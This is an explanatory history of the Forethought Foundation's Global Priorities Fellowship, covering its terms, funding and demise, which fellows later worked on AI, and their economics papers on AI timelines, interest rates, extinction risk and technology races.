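# The Forethought Foundation's Global Priorities Fellowship as an academic route into AI strategy

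## What was the Global Priorities Fellowship, and what did it offer?

The Global Priorities Fellowship was a programme for graduate students, mainly in economics and philosophy, who wanted to study how to improve the very long-term future. It offered them £5,000 a year, an annual event in Oxford and contact with other researchers with the same interest. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, a small organisation based in Oxford, opened it to applications in late 2018. In 2023 the fellowship merged with a summer programme at the University of Oxford, and there is no sign that it has run since.

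The fellowship takes its name from global priorities research, which studies how people and institutions should spend limited resources to improve the world as much as possible. The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellowship*, the advertisement for the first round, places this field at the intersection of economics, philosophy, mathematics and the social sciences. Much of the field concerns longtermism, the view that positively influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the main one.

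AI strategy is research on how society, governments and developers should handle advanced AI, as distinct from the engineering of safe systems. The fellowship was not designed to train people for it. But people who worry about the far future have an obvious reason to think about AI, and some fellows went on to do so, which is why the programme has a place in the history of AI strategy.

### The foundation and the institute

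The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation and announced it on 4 December 2018, according to *Forethought Foundation*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum. The EA Forum is the main online forum for effective altruism, a movement MacAskill co-founded that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. The foundation was meant to complement the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre that had opened at the University of Oxford that year.

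The institute ran programmes that brought researchers at every career stage to Oxford, while the foundation would support academics at other universities around the world. The foundation also hoped to make large research grants, and it offered the institute practical help, such as improving visitors' experience and saving staff time.

The foundation wanted research that defended or criticised longtermism, the idea that the long-run effects of our actions matter most, and research on what longtermism would mean for decisions today. It would also support work that was important to the long-run future but never discussed longtermism. A thesis on AI could have qualified as such work, although the foundation did not name AI when it set out these aims.

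It began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and MacAskill meant to turn it into an independent charity in 2019. *The Forethought Foundation is hiring!* (Rodriguez, 2021) still described it as a project of the Centre in March 2021, and it remained inside the same charity for as long as the fellowship lasted.

The foundation used the word "fellow" for two different positions. A Global Priorities Fellow was a student or early-career researcher at a university who received a stipend and support. A research fellow was an employee. The foundation had two research fellows at the start, Aron Vallinder in philosophy and Philip Trammell in economics, and in 2021 Rodriguez advertised for more to work on the foundation's own research agenda and help set it. The difference affects who counts as a product of the fellowship. Trammell, for example, has since written with the economist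 Anton Korinek on growth under transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the human condition at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That paper is not evidence of the effect of a £5,000 stipend, because the foundation hired Trammell as a researcher.

### The first round

The first advertisement went up on PhilJobs, a job board for philosophers, on 19 November 2018, two weeks before MacAskill's announcement. It listed five vacancies and a deadline of 27 December. Full-time master's and PhD students from any country and in any year of study could apply, including those who would not start their course until autumn 2019. They did not need a background in global priorities research, and the Forethought Foundation said it welcomed newcomers. Payments were to begin in September 2019.

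Fellows applied for one year and could then extend the fellowship, by a simple procedure, until they finished their degree. The stipend was £5,000 a year (about $6,500 at the time), which was too little to live on in Oxford or Boston. The foundation did not expect fellows to live on it, and suggested they spend it on research expenses such as conference fees or a computer.

Only fellows could enter a separate competition for a larger award, full PhD funding, and the foundation told applicants that they would have a good chance of winning. A winner starting a PhD in 2019 would be funded from the first day. This could determine whether a student without a funded place did a PhD at all. Many economics PhD students already have funding, and for them the fellowship was a supplement to a career already under way.

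The foundation also planned to fund a yearly workshop where fellows could discuss their work with senior researchers and one another, and it encouraged them to keep in touch online between workshops. It also paid for sessions with a productivity coach, because it believed that learning to work well makes a large difference to what a researcher produces. Otherwise, fellows stayed at their own universities with their existing supervisors.

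To give applicants an idea of what it was looking for, the foundation listed some sample questions in philosophy:

- Which moral theories support concern for the very long-term future, and what should someone do who is unsure which theory is right?
- How bad would human extinction be, and how much of the loss would lie in future welfare as opposed to things like scientific and artistic achievement?
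- Is the continuation of the human race good or bad in expectation, and should we care more about avoiding the worst futures than about securing the best?
- Would any sufficiently good civilisation converge on the correct moral view? If it takes special conditions, broad improvements to society might be worth more than work to prevent extinction.
- Is maximising expected value the right rule even for tiny probabilities of enormous amounts of value?

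The last of these matters to the case for longtermism. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this rule, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives is worth 1,000 lives (10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵), which is better than saving 900 for certain. Many people find that absurd. But arguments for longtermism often rely on sums of this kind, because the number of people who might live in the future is so large. If the rule fails for tiny probabilities, some of those arguments may fail too.

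None of the questions mentions AI. I would be wrong to read too much into that, one might say, and the reasons are simple:

 the advertisement addressed philosophers, and the foundation offered the list only as a set of examples, with more on its website and in the institute's research agenda. Still, a student could apply in 2018 without the slightest interest in AI, and the foundation did not use the subject to attract anyone.

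### How the terms changed

By 2022 the fellowship had become closely linked to the Global Priorities Institute's Early Career Conference Programme (ECCP), which brought PhD students, postdocs and junior faculty in economics and philosophy to Oxford for four weeks each June. The institute took applications for both programmes on one form, and everyone on the ECCP automatically became a Global Priorities Fellow unless they opted out.

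The terms of the fellowship had also changed. Early-career postdocs could join, though without the stipend. Students still received £5,000, but they could renew it only once, for a second year, whereas the first fellows could renew until they finished their degree. The listed benefits no longer included the competition for full PhD funding. Coaching, the fellows' event and the community remained, along with an invitation to one of the institute's research workshops. These changes made the fellowship cheaper per person and easier to combine with other support, but it probably had less influence on whether someone did a PhD.

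The ECCP offered far more contact. In 2022 it ran from 6 June to 1 July, and the institute paid for travel and accommodation. Each visitor chose a research project, worked on it under a member of the institute's research team, discussed it with the other visitors and presented it at a closing conference. ECCP applicants had to submit a research proposal of up to a page, while those applying only for the fellowship sent a writing sample. Master's students could hold the fellowship but not join the ECCP.

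One fellow might therefore have spent a month in Oxford with a supervisor, while another in the same cohort might have received £5,000 and come to an event. The Forethought Foundation's list of the 2022 cohort, *Global Priorities Fellows*, consists mostly of doctoral students in economics and philosophy and does not separate the two groups.

The two programmes merged in 2023. The Global Priorities Institute's notice for that year, *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*, required every fellow to spend four weeks in Oxford, from 12 June to 7 July. The work was less ambitious than on the old ECCP. Fellows developed a plan for a new research project under a supervisor and presented it at a workshop. The institute then encouraged them to carry out the project and meet their supervisor again during the following year. It also invited them all to a reunion the next June and offered those who had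 finished a chance to present their paper and compete for a prize. Graduate students also received the £5,000.

The merger solved the problem of uneven contact but undid much of the original division of labour. The foundation had set out to support academics outside Oxford, and its fellowship now consisted mainly of a visit there.

### The money

At launch, MacAskill was seeking £1.5 million to fund the whole foundation in 2019 and 2020, and had raised £450,000. A rough budget set aside £300,000 for staff and contractors, £170,000 for rent, travel and other running costs, and between £650,000 and £1 million for programmes, which included the fellowship, PhD scholarships and small research grants.

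One early funder was the EA Meta Fund, a pool of donations for organisations that help others to do good. It paid the foundation $64,000 on 8 March 2019, an eighth of what it gave out in that round. The fund's managers argued in EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019) that academic papers last, that influential academics may cite them, and that a paper conveys a complicated argument more faithfully than a talk or a blog post. They expected progress to be slow and expensive, since leading journals might accept only a few such papers a year. They did not mention AI among their reasons. They put the foundation's remaining funding gap at £400,000 to £800,000, depending on how many programmes it ran. If the budget had not changed since December, the foundation had raised about £700,000 by then.

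The rest of the money seems to have followed. The Centre's charity was renamed Effective Ventures in August 2022, which is why Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) covers the Forethought Foundation. Forethought's fund stood at £1,538,923 on 1 July 2020. Over the next twelve months it took in almost nothing and spent £625,011, including £258,080 on grants.

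Spending then jumped to £3,949,494 in the year to June 2022, counting both the British charity and its American sister organisation. Little of the increase went to fellows. The largest item was £1,660,504 for marketing, in a year when the foundation was preparing to launch *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on longtermism. Grants came to £851,806, but the accounts give no separate figure for the fellowship. The trustees' objectives for the year included grants, networking and mentorship for the fellows "and other researchers", and the foundation also paid for other academic projects, such as a summer economics course in Oxford.

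For the following year, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) puts the foundation's spending at £1,733,458. Most of the apparent drop comes from leaving out the American charity's spending. The British charity alone had spent about £1.96 million on the foundation the year before.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker and the parent charity's main funder, also gave the foundation £278,488 in 2023 to promote academic research on global priorities. It filed the grant under its work on global catastrophic risks, so it presumably valued the research partly for its relevance to those risks, but the grant's stated purpose does not mention AI.

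### How it ended

The fellowship did not run in 2024. The Global Priorities Institute planned to hold the next one from 15 June to 10 July 2025. The foundation was again to pay the stipends, though the institute marked the stipend "to be confirmed".

By this time the foundation was turning towards AI. It began research on AI governance in 2022–23, and the next year it explored how the world might navigate a transition to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, and then made this its central focus. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) records that decision and the arrival of a new executive director, but does not mention the fellowship. The FTX Foundation, one of the parent charity's larger funders, had gone bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later the trustees decided to turn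 all the charity's projects into independent organisations and eventually close it. Either event could have made a small academic programme harder to sustain, but the trustees did not link them to the fellowship, and the change of focus is a sufficient explanation without them.

The 2025 programme probably never took place. The Global Priorities Institute's page gave two conflicting application dates, autumn or winter 2024 and autumn or winter 2025, the second of which was after the programme was due to end. No list of fellows or notice of the event has been found. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, three weeks after the programme's planned last day, so it could not have held the reunion and workshop it had promised for the following summer. In its closing statement, the institute praised the summer fellowship for introducing many early-career researchers to the field, but did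 not say when it last ran.

When the AI research group now called Forethought launched publicly in 2025, its team confirmed that the Forethought Foundation was no longer operating in most relevant senses and that the foundation's fellowship programmes had been wound down.

The shared name causes a good deal of confusion. Forethought is a new AI group, with MacAskill among its four founders, that started in mid-2024 using the old foundation's legal and administrative structure. It kept the name after considering hundreds of others and liking none better. The EA Forum dates the foundation's closure to 2024, while Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) treats Forethought as one continuous project that left the charity on 28 February 2025. The Forum's version is more useful for the history of the fellowship because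 the new group never ran it, and working there does not make someone a former fellow.

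## Who were the fellows, and how many went on to work on AI?

At least six of the 51 fellows on the foundation's surviving lists went on to work on AI professionally. The number is probably higher, because the lists are incomplete and the current jobs of several fellows who studied AI as students are unconfirmed. Most fellows studied something else, and only one of the six had mentioned anything related to AI in their biography on the foundation's website.

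### The surviving lists

The earlier list, the Forethought Foundation's page on its 2019 fellows, has 14 people. It includes only those who returned for a second year in 2020, so it leaves out anyone who finished a degree or lost interest after the first. The foundation had advertised five places. Either it took many more fellows than that, or the five places were only for philosophers, which would fit the four philosophers on the list.

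The later list covers the 2022 cohort of 37 people. The 2019 page refers readers to a separate page for the new fellows of 2020, but searches found no copy of it and no list for 2021 or 2023. The foundation was recruiting for 2021. *EA Updates for January 2021* (2021), a monthly digest of effective altruism news, listed an application deadline of 10 January. Calvin Baker's EA Forum profile mentions a summer as a global priorities fellow at the institute in 2023, when Baker was a philosophy doctoral student at Princeton.

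Even the 2022 list has gaps. A Yale philosopher who is not on it lists a Global Priorities Fellowship for 2022–23 in a CV on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. The PhilPeople entry for Fırat Akova, who finished a philosophy PhD at Warwick in 2021, includes the same fellowship, but Akova is on neither list. With these two, there were at least 54 fellows, and the three missing cohorts could easily double the total.

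### What they studied

| | 2019 fellows who returned in 2020 | 2022 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10 | 18 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 15 |
| Other fields | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 37 |
| Biography mentions AI | 0 | 6 |

A few fellows are hard to classify by field. The economists counted here include a student of sustainable development who trained in economics, and the philosophers include a historian and philosopher of science. The four in other fields were a political theorist, a psychologist, a legal academic and a student taking a law degree alongside a PhD.

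Nearly all the fellows were graduate students. Only three of the 14 and four of the 37 were at Oxford, so the foundation mostly supported people elsewhere, as it had intended. But every fellow on the two lists was at a university in Europe, North America or Australia. Some were already involved in effective altruism. Of the 2019 fellows, Signe Savén sat on the board of Effective Altruism Sweden, Petra Kosonen was on the committee of the Oxford group, and Max Negele had interned at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

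In the last row of the table, a biography counts if it lists AI, machine learning, automation or artificial agents among the fellow's studies or interests. Even this generous rule excludes everyone on the 2019 list, including Zoë Hitzig, who had written about big data and the algorithms that allocate school places, and Lisa Ho, who had a degree in computer science and mathematical economics.

The six people it picks out in the Forethought Foundation's 2022 cohort had quite different interests:

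- Nicholas Emery-Xu, an economist at UCLA, studied how machine learning affects innovation and growth, and the risks of competition over technology.
- Eric Donald, an economist at Boston University, worked on how the tax system should respond to automation, among other things.
- Fergus McCormack, about to start an economics PhD at Cambridge, listed AI as an interest next to growth, happiness and existential risk.
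- Jen Semler, a philosopher at Oxford, was writing a thesis on whether machines can be moral agents.
- Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at Michigan, was interested in how artificial agents might reason about norms.
- Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, used reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, to choose investment portfolios.

Emery-Xu's work is the only clear case of AI strategy, though Donald's and McCormack's interests come close. Semler and de Font-Reaulx were working on the philosophy of AI, and Maresca was using AI as a tool for finance. Development economics was a more common applied interest than AI, appearing in seven of the 37 biographies.

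These counts are only a rough guide to the fellows' interests, because a four-sentence biography describes a thesis and can leave out other interests. Only about ten of the 37 biographies mention the long-term future, future generations or existential risk, which were supposedly the point of the fellowship. Eight of the 14 on the 2019 list do, so the earlier group looks much more concerned with the far future, yet none of its members mentioned AI.

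The foundation may also have changed the biographies since first posting them. The 2022 page shows signs of later editing. Its entries are in alphabetical order by first name except for four that seem to have been added afterwards, and a fragment of one fellow's biography appears at the end of another's. A fellow who started working on AI in 2023 could have asked the foundation to update their biography.

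### The six who moved into AI

Four of the six come from the 2019 list. Philip Trammell was then a graduate student at Oxford, studying whether philanthropists could influence the future through trusts that grow for centuries before paying out. He is now a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and a research scholar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, where he works on economic growth and AI, according to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell*. He belongs in the count because the foundation listed him as a fellow, although it also employed him.

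Hitzig is the only one of the six known to have worked for an AI company. As a fellow, she was an economics student at Harvard working on public goods and social insurance. She finished her PhD in 2023, specialising in privacy, transparency and algorithms, then spent two years at OpenAI, where she helped guide safety policies and shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she believed OpenAI might have lost interest in some of the larger problems AI poses for society, though she did not object to advertising as such. She has since returned to Harvard as a Junior Fellow of its Society of Fellows. Her profile at the university's Berkman Klein Center, *Zoë Hitzig*, also lists a talk on AI and the concentration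 of power scheduled for April 2026.

The other two both went to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants on AI among other causes. Zach Freitas-Groff studied economics at Stanford and worked on how to value the long-term effects of policies. He now investigates possible AI grants, and Longview Philanthropy's *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff* lists the Forethought Foundation among the supporters of his PhD. Tyler John argued in his philosophy dissertation at Rutgers that future generations should have a right to vote, or some political equivalent. Longview Philanthropy's *Dr Tyler John* describes him as the head of its grantmaking on the governance of emerging technologies, especially AI, but that page is an old copy and he may no longer hold the role.

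Basil Halperin has the most conventional academic post of the 2022 cohort. He is an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, where he studies monetary policy and what AI means for economic growth. His biography as a fellow listed monetary economics, long-run growth and theory, but did not mention AI. Between the fellowship and this post, he finished his PhD at MIT and spent a year as a postdoc at the Digital Economy Lab, the Stanford group that Trammell also works with, according to the University of Virginia's *Basil Halperin*.

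De Font-Reaulx is the only person who both mentioned AI while a fellow and has a confirmed job in the field since. *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* reports that he co-founded Sophron Research, a non-profit that does evaluations, which here most likely means tests of how AI systems behave. The notice comes from the Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human autonomy and had given him a grant earlier. His CV (de Font-Reaulx, 2023) confirms that he held the fellowship and lists its value as about $6,300.

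By this count, four of the 14 fellows on the first list went on to work on AI, compared with two of the 37 on the second. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The 2019 fellows have had three more years to find jobs, and some of the 2022 cohort had not begun their PhDs when they joined, so they may still be students. The first list also includes only fellows who came back for a second year, who were probably keener on the subject.

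The larger problem is that the current jobs of several likely candidates are unconfirmed. Among the 2022 fellows these are Emery-Xu, Maresca, Donald and Semler, as well as McCormack. If all five still work on AI, the total rises from six of 51 (12%) to eleven (22%). It could be higher still, because Halperin, Hitzig and the others moved into AI without having mentioned it as fellows. Nicholas Otis, Brian Jabarian and Negele from the first list and Harry Lloyd from the second, whose current jobs are also unconfirmed, could have done the same.

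### Fellows who worked on other things

Fellows who went into AI are easier to find, since AI organisations publish staff pages and journalists write about them. But much of the work that the foundation and the institute admired most was unrelated to AI. In 2022 they jointly gave prizes for research on global priorities, and both awards for graduate students went to fellows. Danny Bressler, from the 2019 list, won in economics for a paper on the mortality cost of carbon, the number of deaths that additional emissions will cause. Karri Heikkinen, from the 2022 cohort, won in philosophy for a paper that tested longtermism against moral views on which small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. Global Priorities Institute's *Prizes in Global Priorities Research* (2022) lists six winning papers, none of which seems from its title to be about AI.

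Owen Clifton, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, spent June 2022 at the institute working on what we owe to future generations if morality is not only about producing the best outcomes. According to Queen's University's *Owen Clifton awarded visitorship at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute*, the institute liked the work enough to invite Clifton back for a term in 2023, an offer it made to very few former fellows. The fellowship was meant to encourage careers much like this one, in which a philosopher based elsewhere works on the long-term future and keeps a connection to Oxford.

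David Bernard, a 2022 fellow who studied causal inference and long-term forecasting at the Paris School of Economics, left academia without going into AI, as far as the record shows. Bernard's EA Forum profile, which may be out of date, lists a research post at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and an earlier one at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. This looks like a success for the fellowship as a route into effective altruist organisations, and some of the fellows' AI careers may be better described that way too.

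Many other fellows worked in fields far from AI. The 2022 cohort included people working on earthquake and tsunami risk, the philosophy of psychiatry, discrimination, and the ethics of altering the human genome. Baker, from the 2023 cohort, whose list is missing, works on ethics and Buddhist philosophy.

### Aschenbrenner and Thornley

Leopold Aschenbrenner could easily be mistaken for an alumnus of the fellowship. He worked at OpenAI and in 2024 published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays predicting superintelligence within a few years. In 2021, having just graduated from Columbia University, he said in Then Do Better's *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*, "Next year I'm working as a research fellow at Forethought." He was referring to the foundation's staff post, not the student fellowship. He is on neither surviving list of fellows, and in the interview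 he did not mention starting a graduate degree, which the fellowship normally required. Because the 2021 list is missing, he could conceivably have held both positions, as Trammell did, but nothing suggests that he did.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on decision theory for artificial agents, was even closer to the programme. He took a doctorate at Oxford between 2019 and 2022, was a Parfit Scholar at the institute, spent part of 2023 as a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and then returned to the institute as a postdoc. The University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* does not list a Global Priorities Fellowship. This is weak evidence, because it also omits the Parfit scholarship, but Thornley is missing from both of the foundation's lists too. Unless one of the lost lists turns up and names him, his work on AI is part of the institute's history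 rather than the fellowship's.

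## What have former fellows contributed to the study of advanced AI?

The former fellows' clearest contributions to AI strategy are in economics. Basil Halperin and two co-authors used interest rates to infer how soon investors expect transformative AI. Philip Trammell worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner on whether faster growth makes human extinction more or less likely, and Nicholas Emery-Xu helped model a race between states to build a dangerous technology. Fellows in philosophy also studied AI, and Semler wrote a thesis on machine moral agency, but the economists' papers bear more directly on what governments and developers should do.

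### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted their argument on the EA Forum in January 2023. Halperin was in the 2022 cohort, so he was probably still a fellow. Long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) were low, and the three claimed that they would be very high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

The reasoning starts with a saver. Someone who puts aside a dollar today gets back 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. But people are impatient, they might be dead by then, and if they are going to be much richer next year, an extra dollar will matter less to them. For saving to be just worthwhile, the interest rate has to make up for all of this:

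1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ / (1 − δ)

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If the rate were any lower, people would save less and borrow more until it rose. For small numbers the formula is close to a simpler one, which economists call the Ramsey rule and usually write with δ folded into impatience:

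r = ρ + δ + σg

With impatience of 1% and a σ of one, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, gives a rate of 31%. If growth stays at 2% but humanity faces a 2% chance of extinction each year, the rate is about 5%.

Interest rates rise if investors expect AI to make everyone rich, and also if they expect it to kill everyone. This is why the authors preferred interest rates to share prices, which extinction risk would lower and growth might raise. The drawback is that a high rate would not show which outcome investors expected.

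At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a model to estimate what the rate should have been. In the model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The table shows how different forecasts affect the 30-year rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
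|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

Real rates in the paper's data had never gone above 5%. The paper concluded that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI within ten years.

This depends on whether real rates follow expected growth in practice, which economists dispute. Most earlier studies estimated expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. A longer version that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), used inflation-linked bonds, which pay a real rate directly, along with professional forecasts for 89 countries. With inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected GDP growth was associated with a real rate 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample, which used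 ordinary bonds and subtracted forecast inflation, the figure was only 0.2 points, and expected growth explained about 1% of the variation in rates.

Using changes over time, they estimated σ at roughly 0.5 on average. That weakens the prediction, but it still counts against short timelines, since growth of 30% would imply a rate of about 16%. However, no country in the data expected growth close to 30%, so this calculation extrapolates far beyond the data.

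Less extreme growth would also raise interest rates. In a 2022 paper that Chow and colleagues cite, Emery-Xu, another fellow from Halperin's cohort, estimated with Tamay Besiroglu and Neil Thompson that the economy would grow three to eight times faster if research in general relied on capital, such as computers, as heavily as computer vision research does. Starting from 2%, growth would rise to 6% to 16% a year, and interest rates would be 7% to 17% under the Ramsey rule with a σ of one.

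The evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates is indirect. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they cannot show how much a risk to everyone would move interest rates.

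### Are timelines long, or are markets wrong?

The paper offered two explanations for the low rates: either transformative AI is probably decades away, or investors have failed to see it coming and bonds are badly mispriced. If investors are wrong, there is a lot of money to be made. They held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, and a three-percentage-point rise in rates would have cut the value of those bonds by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Counting only longer bonds, the paper put the sum at stake at $1 trillion. It leaned towards long timelines, on the grounds that sharp investors were unlikely to leave so much money unclaimed.

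But a well-informed investor might not bother to bet against bonds. A fund manager who is sure that AI will either kill everyone or make everyone rich in 2035 would have no use for the profits in the first case and little need for them in the second. If most well-informed investors thought this way, bond prices could stay wrong for years.

Chow and colleagues replied that the bet pays off when other investors change their minds, which could happen long before AI arrives. The bet fails if AI kills everyone so suddenly that prices cannot adjust first. To refuse it on those grounds, an investor must believe in a very fast takeoff and doubt other investors' foresight.

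They also answered that anyone who expects extinction can gain without waiting for the market, by borrowing and spending now. With a 50% chance of extinction next year and an interest rate of zero, the expected repayment on a $10 loan is only $5. Such a person would want to borrow until the rate reached 100%.

I find the point about borrowing more convincing because it is the same decision about saving that produces the Ramsey rule. In practice, few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at the government's rate, and anyone who does must repay the loan if the world does not end. Betting against bonds is also risky. The paper warns that rates could move the wrong way first and force an investor to give up the position.

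Another objection, made in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, is that "economic growth" is "not really one thing". Trammell had already shown that if growth keeps bringing new products, an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich people become. For example, someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing has a good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accepted that in this case abundance might not raise interest rates, although extinction risk still would.

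### Interest rates and AI in 2026

Rates have risen since the paper came out. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years. He still saw no sign that investors expected growth of 30%. He thought most of the rise since the pandemic probably came from monetary policy, with some upward pressure from companies borrowing to build data centres. He said rates could be used to rule out an imminent explosion in growth, but accepted that it would be hard to tell from them whether growth was heading for 5%.

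Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that the rise in long-term yields might reflect hopes of an AI productivity boom, as Yasmin reported in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026). The timing of the rise does not support this. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but in the three-day windows around major AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

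In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) had already found the same pattern. Christensen and Rudebusch borrowed their approach, so the two results are not fully independent. The latest version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed down for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI.

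This fits poorly with the interest-rate argument, which implies that news of faster AI progress should have raised yields. In a simple model, the falls would mean that each release cut expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that comes to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi found these figures surprisingly large and looked for other explanations.

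Caleb Maresca, another fellow from the 2022 cohort, models how AI could lower interest rates in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI can shift wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. If the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds own few shares, or depend on wages that AI threatens, they may expect to become poorer while the economy booms. They then save more, which lowers the safe interest rate. In Maresca's main scenario, the rate drops almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

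Chow and colleagues considered inequality in 2023 and thought it would make little difference, since prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy, who would be the ones getting richer. So the disagreement is about whose saving determines the price of safe bonds. Maresca's own results have also changed sign. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he modelled households competing to own a share of future AI labour, and one-year rates rose to 10–16%.

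Both of Maresca's papers came out after any 2022 fellowship would have ended. Together they weaken the argument Halperin made as a fellow. Low interest rates are still hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of extinction, but they are weak evidence that investors have ruled out an AI boom.

### Does faster growth make extinction more likely?

Chow and colleagues took the risk of extinction as given, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked how it depends on economic growth. Aschenbrenner, who is not known to have been a Global Priorities Fellow, began the work alone. By November 2019 he had shared a draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, written while he was a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. In a 2020 version, he thanked Trammell, then a Global Priorities Fellow, for his "generous mentorship". Trammell had become a co-author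 by 2024.

In the 2020 version, society can put its research effort into technology that raises consumption or technology that makes life safer. While people are poor they mostly want more consumption, so danger grows with the economy. As they get richer, more consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity might now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but get humanity through this period sooner.

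The inverted U depends on how people value consumption. If giving up 1% of their consumption always reduces their welfare by the same amount, however rich they are, people will give up a larger share of it to protect their lives as they get richer, because a richer life is worth more. The curve also depends on safety research being effective enough. If danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly, a catastrophe may be unavoidable in the end.

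Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress can also reduce existential risk without anyone choosing to spend more on safety, because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology. If a stage of development carries a 0.1% risk of extinction every year and lasts 100 years, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving it. If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the chance is about 95%.

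Speeding up technological development can lower total risk when the danger comes from living with a technology, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from introducing a new technology, going faster only brings it forward, and if haste makes the introduction more dangerous, total risk goes up. Advanced AI could easily be like this. In a differently worded abstract of *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) acknowledge that sufficiently extreme risks from acceleration itself, or sufficiently bad policy, could cancel the benefit.

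The 2024 result also concerns acceleration across all sectors at once, so it does not support speeding up AI while AI safety work stays at its present pace.

The newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, from December 2025, challenges the idea that stopping growth is safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, standing still leaves people exposed to it, while growth can bring protective technology or the wealth to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Speeding up growth to that rate can increase both consumption and safety, but going beyond it trades safety for consumption, so the result does not support growing as fast as possible.

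Much of this assumes that someone is choosing sensibly on behalf of everyone. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries might keep building dangerous technology no matter how rich they became, because they feared a rival that did so would conquer them.

### Races between rival states

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which Emery-Xu wrote with Andrew Park and Robert Trager, is about that fear. It appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024. An early draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager), dates from June 2022. Emery-Xu was in that year's cohort, so he had probably begun the project before becoming a fellow. The draft used advanced AI as its main example, while the published version is about powerful military technology in general.

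The players are states racing to deploy such a technology. Each chooses how much safety to give up for better performance. Better performance raises its chance of winning, but less safety makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster harms every state, including the careful ones.

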